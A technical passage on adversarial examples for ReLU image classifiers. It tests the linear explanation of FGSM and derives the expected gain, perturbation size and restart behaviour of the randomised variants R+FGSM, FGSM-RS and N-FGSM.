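A trained ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its departure from linearity can be measured exactly. Along the straight line from an image ($t = 0$) to its FGSM version ($t = 1$), a first-layer unit that receives the input $-1 + 4t$ is off until $t = 0.25$ and on afterwards. The whole network is linear between consecutive switches of its units. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find every switching point by working through the network layer by layer. This gives the exact pieces, whereas sampling points along the line could miss a short one.

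They used the method to test a strict form of the linear explanation, under which an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece. For FGSM images that the network misclassified, they counted the linear pieces per unit of distance along the FGSM line and along a line in a random direction. They tested networks trained with ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and DiffAI, which trains a network on provable bounds on its worst-case outputs. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

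| Dataset | Training | Pieces on FGSM line ÷ pieces on random line | Pieces in ordinary network ÷ pieces in this network, FGSM line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | – |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
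| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) |

The strict form of the linearity explanation fails because the FGSM lines crossed many linear pieces. On CIFAR-10, they crossed clearly more than random lines did. On MNIST, the difference was weaker, and for about a quarter of the digits the ordinary network had no more pieces along the FGSM line than along the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer pieces. That figure matches the top of the range for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, where the median is 3.37. PGD training had a much smaller effect, and on MNIST the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of pieces, or whether something else causes both.

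The count may be higher along FGSM lines because a successful one has to cross a decision boundary, a surface where the predicted label changes, while a random line of the same length usually doesn't. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which trained ReLU classifiers became flat near data points and concentrated their bends around these boundaries.

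A network can have many linear pieces and still be nearly linear, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. Bubeck and colleagues studied random two-layer ReLU networks. By a rough calculation, a step of length 1 in such a network with 3,072 inputs and 200,000 hidden units switches about 1,150 of the units on or off, so the step crosses more than a thousand pieces. But each unit contributes so little that the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length.

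### What a 250% error refutes

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a weaker requirement than exact linearity, that the gradient stay reasonably constant along the line. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later linear piece, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was over 250%. In Daniely and Mehalel's proof, the gradient changes by at most a third of its starting length, so the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur tested were far outside the conditions the proof needs.

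The figure is strong evidence against using the starting gradient to predict what a trained network does along the whole step. It says much less about whether the step will succeed. The exact rise in the loss is

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) = \varepsilon \int_0^1 \mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x + t\delta, y)\, dt,$$

with $\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ as before. Only the part of the gradient that lies along the step enters the integral, and the rest can change freely.

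Whether one step works depends on the direction of the gradient error as well as its size. Suppose that a network has 3,072 inputs, that every entry of the starting gradient has size 1, and that further along the line each entry has moved up or down at random by 2.5. The gradient error is then 250%, but the random changes mostly cancel in the dot product with the step. They typically add or subtract about $2.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 139$, against a starting value of 3,072, so the slope along the step is off by less than 5%. A change in only the gradient's length is also harmless. In the 100-weight model of the previous section, each entry of the loss gradient grows from 0.027 to 0.073 during the step, yet FGSM is exact. However, an error of only 100% pointing directly against the starting gradient would reduce the slope to zero.

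For the linear explanation to explain why FGSM works, the slope at the original input has to be a good guide to the average slope over the whole step. It isn't enough for the average slope to be positive. The integral of the slope along the path is the change in loss, so a positive average only means that the loss is higher at the end than at the start. This doesn't guarantee a wrong label, since the loss can rise without the input reaching a decision boundary.

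The ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that networks often aren't close to linear over the whole step, since the error rate stayed near two-thirds while the budget grew sixteenfold. If the initial slope had persisted, the longer steps should have pushed many more images over a decision boundary. For roughly a third of the images, the slope evidently didn't persist, or a later part of the path undid the gain. FGSM needs only a short stretch of favourable slope to succeed on the others, because ordinary networks have decision boundaries so close to their inputs.

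### Later measurements

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) directly examined the logits along adversarial steps in robustly trained networks from RobustBench. The logits stayed close to the straight lines predicted by the gradient at the original image, though they curved more for one image that AutoAttack also failed to break. This favours the linear explanation, but only for networks trained to resist attack, which tend to be smoother than ordinary ones.

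That robust networks can be close to linear may seem to contradict the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". For a linear two-class score, however, the most an attacker can gain is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, which depends on how steep the function is. A nearly linear function with a gentle slope resists small perturbations, and FGSM finds its worst case. (Networks trained on one-step attacks can be an exception, since such training may create curvature that misleads FGSM.)

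*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far a linear approximation holds in a small network given ordinary training on MNIST. The test used 50 digits and counted the approximation as valid while its output had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the true output. The approximation held for a distance of about 0.4 along the input directions with the strongest effect on the network, and about 1.2 along the weakest. FGSM at a budget of 0.25 moves an MNIST digit by up to $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$ in L2 distance, less whatever clipping removes. If the network's input pixels run from 0 to 1, this step is far longer than either distance, and a sign step would need a budget of about 0.014 to stay within 0.4. FGSM also relies most heavily on the strongest directions, where the approximation fails soonest.

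In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 test images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and random directions between the chosen ones usually met a boundary not much further away. The researchers counted only boundary points that were valid images, and for the ordinarily trained network, sometimes as few as 40% of the sampled directions gave such a point. Goodfellow and colleagues were apparently right that adversarial examples occupy broad regions.

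The same boundaries were far from flat, though. Paiton and colleagues found that they curved much more in adversarial directions than in random ones, and that adversarial training reduced this curvature. Broad adversarial regions can therefore exist in a nonlinear network, as long as its boundaries stay close to the input over many directions.

### Rival explanations

Sotoudeh and Thakur cite a 2016 paper by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin as part of the debate over the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting, in which a learned boundary separates the training data correctly but is tilted so that it passes close to the data. For example, suppose that inputs have two features, that the true class depends only on the first, and that an input at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the true boundary. A model whose boundary is tilted by 80 degrees still labels the input correctly,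 but its boundary is only 0.17 away. Moving the input just across the model's boundary reduces its distance to the true boundary only from 1 to 0.97.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a similar condition for linear classifiers in general, showing that a large angle between the learned and true weights is enough for adversarial examples to exist. The example has only two features, so small changes adding up over many dimensions cannot explain it. The two accounts can still be combined, because with high-dimensional data a model's boundary can tilt in many directions without reducing accuracy on the training set. Tilting explains why the boundary is close to an input, and FGSM can exploit a close boundary whenever the gradient at the input points roughly towards it.

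Other accounts concern what networks learn. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several. One is that adversarial examples lie away from the region where natural images occur. Another is that ordinary training rewards "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. Montanari and Wu note that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity, since a nearly linear network could rely on such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others.

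## How do the randomised variants work?

In trained networks the gradient can change greatly along the path of an FGSM step. The randomised variants still use a single gradient, but compute it at a random point near the original input. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write the whole family as one formula:

$$\delta = \psi\big(\eta + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y))\big).$$

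Here $\eta$ is the random start and $\alpha$ is the size of the gradient step. The function $\psi$ either projects the result back into the neighbourhood or leaves it unchanged. With $\eta = 0$, $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and no projection, the formula gives ordinary FGSM. Every variant needs one backward pass, as FGSM does, and drawing the random numbers adds almost no computation.

The table gives the usual settings, with $\rho$ for the size of the random start.

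| Attack | Random start of each feature | Gradient step | Projection | Designed for | Furthest a feature can end from its original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | $\varepsilon$ | Not needed | Attack and training | $\varepsilon$ |
| R+FGSM | $+\rho$ or $-\rho$, with $\rho = \varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon - \rho = \varepsilon/2$ | Not needed | Attack | $\varepsilon$ |
| FGSM-RS | Uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | $1.25\varepsilon$ | Yes | Training | $\varepsilon$ |
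| N-FGSM | Uniform between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | No | Training | $3\varepsilon$ |

### R+FGSM

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* introduced R+FGSM as an attack on networks that had been trained against one-step attacks. It works as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each feature, and add $\rho$ or subtract $\rho$ accordingly. Name the result $x'$.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x'$ and keep only the signs.
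3. Move every feature by $\varepsilon - \rho$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the result to the valid range.

In symbols, with $z$ for a vector of independent normal random numbers, whose signs serve as the coin tosses,

$$x' = x + \rho\, \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \rho)\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)).$$

The paper allows any $\rho$ below $\varepsilon$ and writes it as $\alpha$, the letter most later papers use for the gradient step. Its ImageNet tests used a budget of 16/256 with $\rho = \varepsilon/2$, and the attack stepped toward the least likely class instead of away from the correct one.

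The two steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the attack needs no projection. With $\rho = \varepsilon/2$, every feature ends either at the edge of its allowed range or where it began. For example, if a pixel has a value of 100, the budget is 8 levels and the gradient is positive throughout, the random step moves the pixel to 104 or 96, and the gradient step then moves it to 108 or back to 100.

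The random step moves away from the original input before the gradient is computed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* plotted the loss of an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks and found that it curved sharply close to the image, so the gradient at the image was a poor guide to the loss further out. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, describe the randomised attack as a way to get round gradient masking that one-step training had caused unintentionally.

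Suppose an input has a single feature with an original value of 0, and the budget is 1. The loss rises by 1 per unit as the feature increases, except within 0.1 of the original value, where it falls by 3 per unit. FGSM computes a slope of −3 at the original value and moves the feature to −1, which lowers the loss by 0.6. R+FGSM with $\rho = 0.5$ starts at 0.5 or −0.5. The slope is +1 at both points, so the feature moves up by 0.5. It ends either at 1, where the loss is 0.6 higher than at the original value, or at 0, where the loss is unchanged.

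A random step of 0.05 would not have helped here, because the gradient would still come from the curved region, where it is misleading. A random step of 0.95 would escape that region but leave only 0.05 for the gradient step. The attacker has to choose a $\rho$ that is large enough to escape the region but small enough to leave a useful gradient step, and the method provides no way to measure how wide the region is.

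### FGSM-RS

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, wanted a cheap method for adversarial training. They began from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It also carries the perturbation from one batch of images over to the next. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images should be a good starting point, and guessed that the benefit came simply from starting somewhere other than zero. They therefore drew the start at random:

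1. Add to each feature a random number drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient at this point and keep only the signs.
3. Move every feature by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the neighbourhood, as in PGD.

In symbols, with the projection $\Pi$ now applied to the perturbation,

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

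This is PGD with a random start, stopped after one step.

Wong and colleagues first used a step size of $\alpha = \varepsilon$. With this step, many features end inside the neighbourhood instead of on its boundary, which could make the attack too weak to train on. They tried steps from 1/255 to 16/255 at a budget of 8/255 and got the most robust networks at 10/255, the source of the usual $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$. *SORA* (2026) still uses FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255 as a baseline.

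The methods' names vary between papers. Wong and colleagues label their own method "FGSM" in most of their tables, while de Jorge and colleagues call it RS-FGSM. In an appendix comparing the method with R+FGSM, Wong and colleagues also mistakenly give the random start as $\varepsilon/2$ times a normal random number, without the sign. Taken literally, this would put about 5% of the features outside the neighbourhood before the gradient step. They probably ran the signed version, because their results table describes the start as a hypercube of size 0.15 at a budget of 0.3.

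### N-FGSM

de Jorge and colleagues also designed their variant for training. They treat the noise as data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. On this view the noisy image replaces the original, and FGSM then attacks the noisy image with the full budget:

1. Add to each feature a random number drawn uniformly between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, with $\rho = 2\varepsilon$.
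2. Compute the input gradient at this point and keep only the signs.
3. Move every feature by $\alpha = \varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)), \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon).$$

There is no projection, because the budget is now measured from the noisy image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) draws the same distinction between a random start, where the noise counts as part of the perturbation, and noise augmentation, where it counts as part of the image.

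De Jorge and colleagues raised $\rho$ from its default of $2\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$ at a budget of 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and to $4\varepsilon$ for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On ImageNet they set the noise to 1, which apparently means one times the budget, and at 6/255 they also cut the gradient step to 4/255.

### What a random start costs on a linear loss

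If the loss is exactly linear, so that the gradient $g$ is the same everywhere, FGSM finds the best perturbation within the budget. A randomised attack with the same budget can match it but not beat it, and how much the random start weakens the attack depends on how the attack uses its budget.

Let $m_i = \delta_i\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ be the distance that feature $i$ moves in the direction that raises the loss. The gain in loss is

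$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i |g_i|\, m_i.$$

Under FGSM, $m_i = \varepsilon$ for every feature. Under a randomised attack, $m_i$ varies from run to run, but its mean is the same for every feature, because the random start is equally likely to go either way. The mean of $m_i$ divided by $\varepsilon$ is therefore the attack's mean gain as a share of FGSM's. (These calculations ignore clipping to the valid range.)

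For R+FGSM, the gradient step always contributes $\varepsilon - \rho$, and the coin toss adds or subtracts $\rho$ with equal probability. The mean is therefore $\varepsilon - \rho$, so with $\rho = \varepsilon/2$ the attack achieves 50% of FGSM's gain on average.

For FGSM-RS, the start averages to zero and the gradient step adds $\alpha$, so the mean would be $\alpha$ without the projection. The projection cuts off any movement beyond $\varepsilon$. This happens when the start lies within $\alpha$ of the upper edge, which has probability $\alpha/(2\varepsilon)$. In those cases the overshoot is uniform between 0 and $\alpha$, with a mean of $\alpha/2$. The projection therefore costs $\alpha/(2\varepsilon) \times \alpha/2$ on average, and

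$$\mathbb{E}[m_i] = \alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 2\varepsilon.$$

At $\alpha = \varepsilon$ the mean is $0.75\varepsilon$, or 75% of FGSM's gain. At $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ it is $1.25\varepsilon - 0.39\varepsilon = 0.86\varepsilon$, or 86%. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ it reaches 100%, because the gradient step is as long as the neighbourhood is wide. Every feature then ends on the boundary wherever it started, and the output is identical to FGSM's.

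For N-FGSM, the noise averages to zero, nothing cuts off the gradient step, and the mean is $\varepsilon$, or 100%.

On a linear loss, a random start by itself doesn't change the loss on average, because the starts that raise it and the starts that lower it cancel out. R+FGSM loses half of the gain because it reserves half of the perturbation budget for the random step. FGSM-RS loses part of the gain because projection removes the excess when the start has raised the loss but doesn't make up the shortfall when the start has lowered it.

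The projection removes more of the gradient step as the noise grows. With a gradient step of $\varepsilon$ and a start uniform between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, half of the starts lead past the limit of $\varepsilon$, by $\rho/2$ on average, and the projection removes the excess. The mean perturbation in the gradient's direction is therefore $\varepsilon - \rho/4$ for any $\rho$ up to $2\varepsilon$. Adding a projection to N-FGSM, where $\rho = 2\varepsilon$, would thus cut its gain from 100% to 50%. De Jorge and colleagues observed the same effect when they compared the noise alone with the noise plus the gradient step, projecting both. The projection made the two more alike. They concluded that an attack with a projection has to trade the size of its noise against the strength of its gradient step.

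### The 100-weight model again

In the linear model with 100 weights, FGSM with a budget of 0.2 lowered the score from +1 to −1. Because the score is linear in the input, the shares above apply directly to the fall in the score.

R+FGSM with $\rho = 0.1$ lowers the score by 1 on average, to 0, which is the decision boundary. Each feature lowers the score by either 0.02 or nothing, depending on its coin toss. The attack produces a wrong label only if more than 50 of the 100 features lower the score, which happens in about 46% of runs, whereas FGSM succeeds every time on the same input.

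FGSM-RS lowers the score to −0.5 on average with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and to −0.72 with $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$. The score varies so little between random starts that the attack almost never fails. N-FGSM lowers the score to −1 on average, the same as FGSM.

A randomised attack that stays within the budget can therefore beat FGSM only where the loss isn't linear, and its better gradient has to make up for the gain lost to the random step. Suppose the loss is linear except in a tiny region around the input, all features matter equally, and the gradient at the input has the wrong sign for a share $q$ of them. FGSM then achieves $1 - 2q$ of the best possible gain. R+FGSM takes its gradient outside the region and gets every sign right, but it still achieves only 50%, so it beats FGSM on average only if $q$ exceeds 25%. FGSM-RS at $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ beats FGSM on average once $q$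 exceeds about 7%, provided its start almost always falls outside the region. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls R+FGSM "seemingly weaker" than FGSM. That is true on a linear loss, but R+FGSM did more damage in most of the paper's tests.

### How large are the perturbations?

FGSM moves every feature by $\varepsilon$, so its mean squared perturbation per feature is $\varepsilon^2$. FGSM-RS usually makes smaller changes, because some features move by less than $\varepsilon$. On a linear loss, the size of the perturbation can be calculated separately for each feature.

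Take a feature whose gradient is positive. After the gradient step, and before the projection, its displacement $v = \eta_i + \alpha$ is uniform between $\alpha - \varepsilon$ and $\alpha + \varepsilon$. The projection resets every value above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. A share $\alpha/(2\varepsilon)$ of the values lies there, and each contributes $\varepsilon^2$. The rest keep their own squares:

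$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \int_{\alpha - \varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} v^2\, dv = -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. At $\alpha = \varepsilon$, the three terms are $-\frac{1}{6}\varepsilon^2$, $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$ and $\frac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2$, which add up to $\frac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2$. Raising $\alpha$ to $1.25\varepsilon$ increases the total to $\frac{101}{128}\varepsilon^2$, or about $0.79\varepsilon^2$, and the share of features on the boundary from 50% to 62.5%.

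For R+FGSM with $\rho = \varepsilon/2$, half of the features move by $\varepsilon$ and half don't move, so the mean squared change per feature is $0.5\varepsilon^2$. For N-FGSM, it is the noise variance plus the squared gradient step, or $\rho^2/3 + \alpha^2 = 7/3\,\varepsilon^2$ at the default settings.

| Attack | Mean gain on a linear loss, as a share of FGSM's | Mean final score in the 100-weight model | Mean squared perturbation per feature |
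|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | −1 | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| R+FGSM, $\rho = \varepsilon/2$ | 50% | 0 | $0.50\varepsilon^2$ |
| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = \varepsilon$ | 75% | −0.5 | $0.67\varepsilon^2$ |
| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ | 86% | −0.72 | $0.79\varepsilon^2$ |
| N-FGSM, $\rho = 2\varepsilon$ | 100% | −1 | $2.33\varepsilon^2$ |

The formula for FGSM-RS matches a lemma that Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proved for the whole perturbation. For an input with $n$ features, the lemma states that

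$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} = \sqrt{n}\, \sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

The inequality holds because the mean length can't exceed the square root of the mean squared length. The gap is small for images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimated the mean length by drawing random starts, as did de Jorge and colleagues, and both groups found it close to the bound.

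The lemma's proof relies on an unstated assumption similar to a linear loss. The proof fixes the sign of a feature's gradient and then still treats the feature's start as uniform, which is valid only if the start doesn't influence the sign. Suppose there is only one feature and $\alpha = \varepsilon$. If the loss has a peak at the original value, the gradient always points back towards it, and the mean square of the perturbation is $\varepsilon^2/3$. If the loss has a valley there, the gradient always points away, every start ends on the boundary, and the mean square is $\varepsilon^2$. The lemma gives $2\varepsilon^2/3$, halfway between the two. With thousands of pixels, one pixel's start probably has little influence on the sign of its own gradient, so the formula should be a good approximation for images. Even if it isn't, the projection prevents FGSM-RS from making a longer perturbation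 than FGSM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start's main effect is to shorten the perturbation. At a budget of 8/255 and $\alpha = 10/255$, the root mean square change in FGSM-RS is about 7/255 per feature, the same as in a plain FGSM step of 7/255. A linear approximation is more accurate for a shorter perturbation because its error grows with the square of the length. On a linear loss, the shorter FGSM step would do slightly better than FGSM-RS, with 89% of the gain from a full-budget FGSM step against 86%.

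This argument is based on the size of the perturbation from the original input, but FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random start and extrapolates from there. The distance from the random start to the output is longer. By a calculation like the one above, its mean square per feature is $\alpha^2 - \alpha^3/(3\varepsilon)$, which is $0.91\varepsilon^2$ at $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for FGSM. FGSM-RS therefore relies on the linear approximation over almost as long a distance as FGSM does. De Jorge and colleagues dispute the explanation for a different reason. In their experiments, N-FGSM trained robust networks even though its perturbations are longer than FGSM's.

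### N-FGSM and the edge of the neighbourhood

N-FGSM's 100% in the table isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the attack can exceed the budget. At the default settings, a feature's displacement in the direction of its gradient is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$, so it exceeds $\varepsilon$ half the time. For a CIFAR-10 image with a nominal budget of 8/255, about 1,536 of the 3,072 features would end outside the neighbourhood, and some would move by nearly 24/255. The chance that all of them stay inside is practically zero. With the Gaussian noise that de Jorge and colleagues also tried, the displacement would have no maximum.

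N-FGSM is weak compared with an FGSM attack that could also move every feature by $3\varepsilon$, which would achieve 300% of the gain in the table.

A success rate for N-FGSM at 8/255 isn't comparable with rates for FGSM, R+FGSM or FGSM-RS at 8/255. If N-FGSM changes a label, the altered image is almost certainly outside the neighbourhood, and there may be no adversarial example inside it, so accuracy under N-FGSM is not an upper bound on robust accuracy at that budget. This does not affect the evaluation by de Jorge and colleagues, who used N-FGSM only to train networks and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts inside the normal budget.

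To use N-FGSM as an attack within the budget, one could add a projection, which halves its mean gain on a linear loss, or divide both the noise and the gradient step by three, so that no feature can move by more than $\varepsilon$. Dividing by three would reduce the mean gain to a third of FGSM's, which is less than R+FGSM's.

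## How much do a network's outputs vary between random starts?

FGSM is deterministic for a fixed network, so the same image and budget always give the same perturbation. With a random start, each run on the same image can end at a different point, with a different loss and different class scores. The width of the resulting distribution, called the output spread, determines how much an attacker gains by repeating the attack. A large spread also suggests that the network's loss is not linear, since a linear loss usually allows only a small spread.

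### The spread on a linear loss

Suppose again that the gradient $g$ is the same everywhere. The gradient step of R+FGSM is then the same in every run, and only the coin tosses of size $\rho$ vary. The tosses are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{mean gain} = (\varepsilon - \rho)\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \rho^2 g_i^2} = \rho\,\|g\|_2.$$

At the usual setting of $\rho = \varepsilon/2$, the budget cancels:

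$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean gain}} = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio $\|g\|_2/\|g\|_1$ depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the features. If $k$ features matter equally and the others don't matter at all, it is $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the $n$ entries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\|g\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}$ and $\|g\|_1 \approx \sigma n \sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$. For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 1/44, or 2.3%.

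The other variants multiply the same ratio by a constant, which follows from the mean and mean square of each feature's movement.

| Attack | Standard deviation of a feature's movement | Spread of the gain, CIFAR-10 image | Standard deviation of the final score, 100-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R+FGSM, $\rho = \varepsilon/2$ | $0.50\varepsilon$ | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = \varepsilon$ | $0.32\varepsilon$ | 1.0% | 0.06 |
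| FGSM-RS, $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ | $0.22\varepsilon$ | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| N-FGSM, $\rho = 2\varepsilon$ | $1.15\varepsilon$ | 2.6% | 0.23 |

The third column gives the standard deviation as a share of the mean gain, for a gradient with normally distributed entries. FGSM-RS varies least because the projection stops many features at the same edge.

A spread well above these values suggests curvature, but a gradient concentrated on 100 features would give R+FGSM a spread of 10% even on a linear loss. Anyone using the spread to detect curvature should therefore first calculate $\|g\|_2/\|g\|_1$ from the network's own gradient.

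### The arithmetic of restarts

In the 100-weight model, R+FGSM takes an input with a score of +1 to the decision boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single draw changes the label 46% of the time. If one draw succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent draws succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Five draws succeed about 95% of the time.

This works only because the boundary is close to the average result. The next table shows the same calculation for inputs that the model classifies with larger scores.

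| Score before the attack | Mean score after R+FGSM | One draw | 5 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 14% | 52% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.000009% | 0.00005% | 0.009% |

FGSM always lowers the score by 2.0, so it changes the label of all four inputs with one gradient. When the remaining margin is five standard deviations wide, even a thousand restarts don't make up for the score reduction that R+FGSM loses by using half of its budget on the random step.

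Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, extends this to any linear score. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use it in a proof about gradients at random points. Applied to the coin tosses of R+FGSM, it limits the chance that the random step lowers a score with weights $w$ by $t$ or more:

$$P \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\rho^2 \|w\|_2^2}\right).$$

For the last row of the table, $t = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\|w\|_2 = 1$, so the bound is about four in a million. The true probability is even lower. Doubling the margin raises the bound to the fourth power, so the chance falls quickly as the margin grows.

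The best gain improves slowly with more draws for the same reason. If gains are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2 above. On the CIFAR-10 image with a 2.3% spread, the best of ten R+FGSM draws would raise the gain by about 3.5% over a single draw, and the best of a thousand by about 7%, compared with 100% for plain FGSM.

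$p$ differs from image to image, and an average over the test set doesn't show how much. Suppose that one run succeeds on half of the images. If every image has a 50% chance, at least one of five runs will succeed on about 97% of them, but if the attack always works on one half and never on the other, restarts add nothing. How fast accuracy falls with more restarts therefore indicates how many images the attack can fool from some starts but not others.

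Restarts are common in PGD, and tests show that they make the attack modestly stronger. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 57.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD without restarts. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, ran the attack with 1,000 restarts and lowered accuracy to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images may account for part of the drop.

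The measured success rate also depends on how a paper counts runs. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first averaged the success rate over several PGD runs, then ran PGD from three random starts per image. The success rates rose, but networks with differential attention, a variant of transformer attention, remained more vulnerable than standard ones. Some rise was expected, because counting an attack as successful if any run succeeds cannot give a lower rate than averaging the same runs. For iterative attacks, Carlini and colleagues don't think every test needs random starts, but recommend trying them at least once to check that the results hold.

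### How curvature changes the spread

Curvature can widen the spread in class scores without affecting the spread in loss. In the earlier one-feature model, the logits are 1 for the true class, $x$ for class A and $-x$ for class B. From $x = 0$ with a budget of 2, R+FGSM starts at +1 or −1 and moves outwards to +2 or −2, where the logits are (1, 2, −2) or (1, −2, 2). The loss is identical in both runs, so recording only the loss would miss that the network predicts A in one and B in the other.

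Mądry and colleagues found something similar in real networks. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Yet the final points lay about as far apart as two random points in the neighbourhood, whereas on a linear loss all the runs should have converged on the same corner. The loss also dipped along the line between pairs of final points, and some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image.

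A small spread in loss is therefore weak evidence of linearity, and weak evidence that restarts are useless. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, twenty restarts lowered accuracy by nearly three percentage points, presumably on images whose final loss was close to the level at which the predicted label changes. Five images are too few to show how common such cases are.

A network's outputs may also look nearly linear at random starts even if they curve sharply in the direction of the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the linear approximation on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, both along the FGSM perturbation and towards random corners of the neighbourhood. The error was much higher along the FGSM perturbation.

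A more direct method is to compare gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a uniform random start, so a value of 1 means that the two point the same way. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch (one pass through the training data). If the gradient entries are normally distributed, the two gradients have opposite signs on about 10% of the features at an alignment of 0.95, and on about 48% at 0.05. At 0.95, runs from different starts take similar gradient steps and the linear calculation should roughly hold, but at 0.05 their gradient steps are almost unrelated.

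### Starts chosen to diversify the outputs

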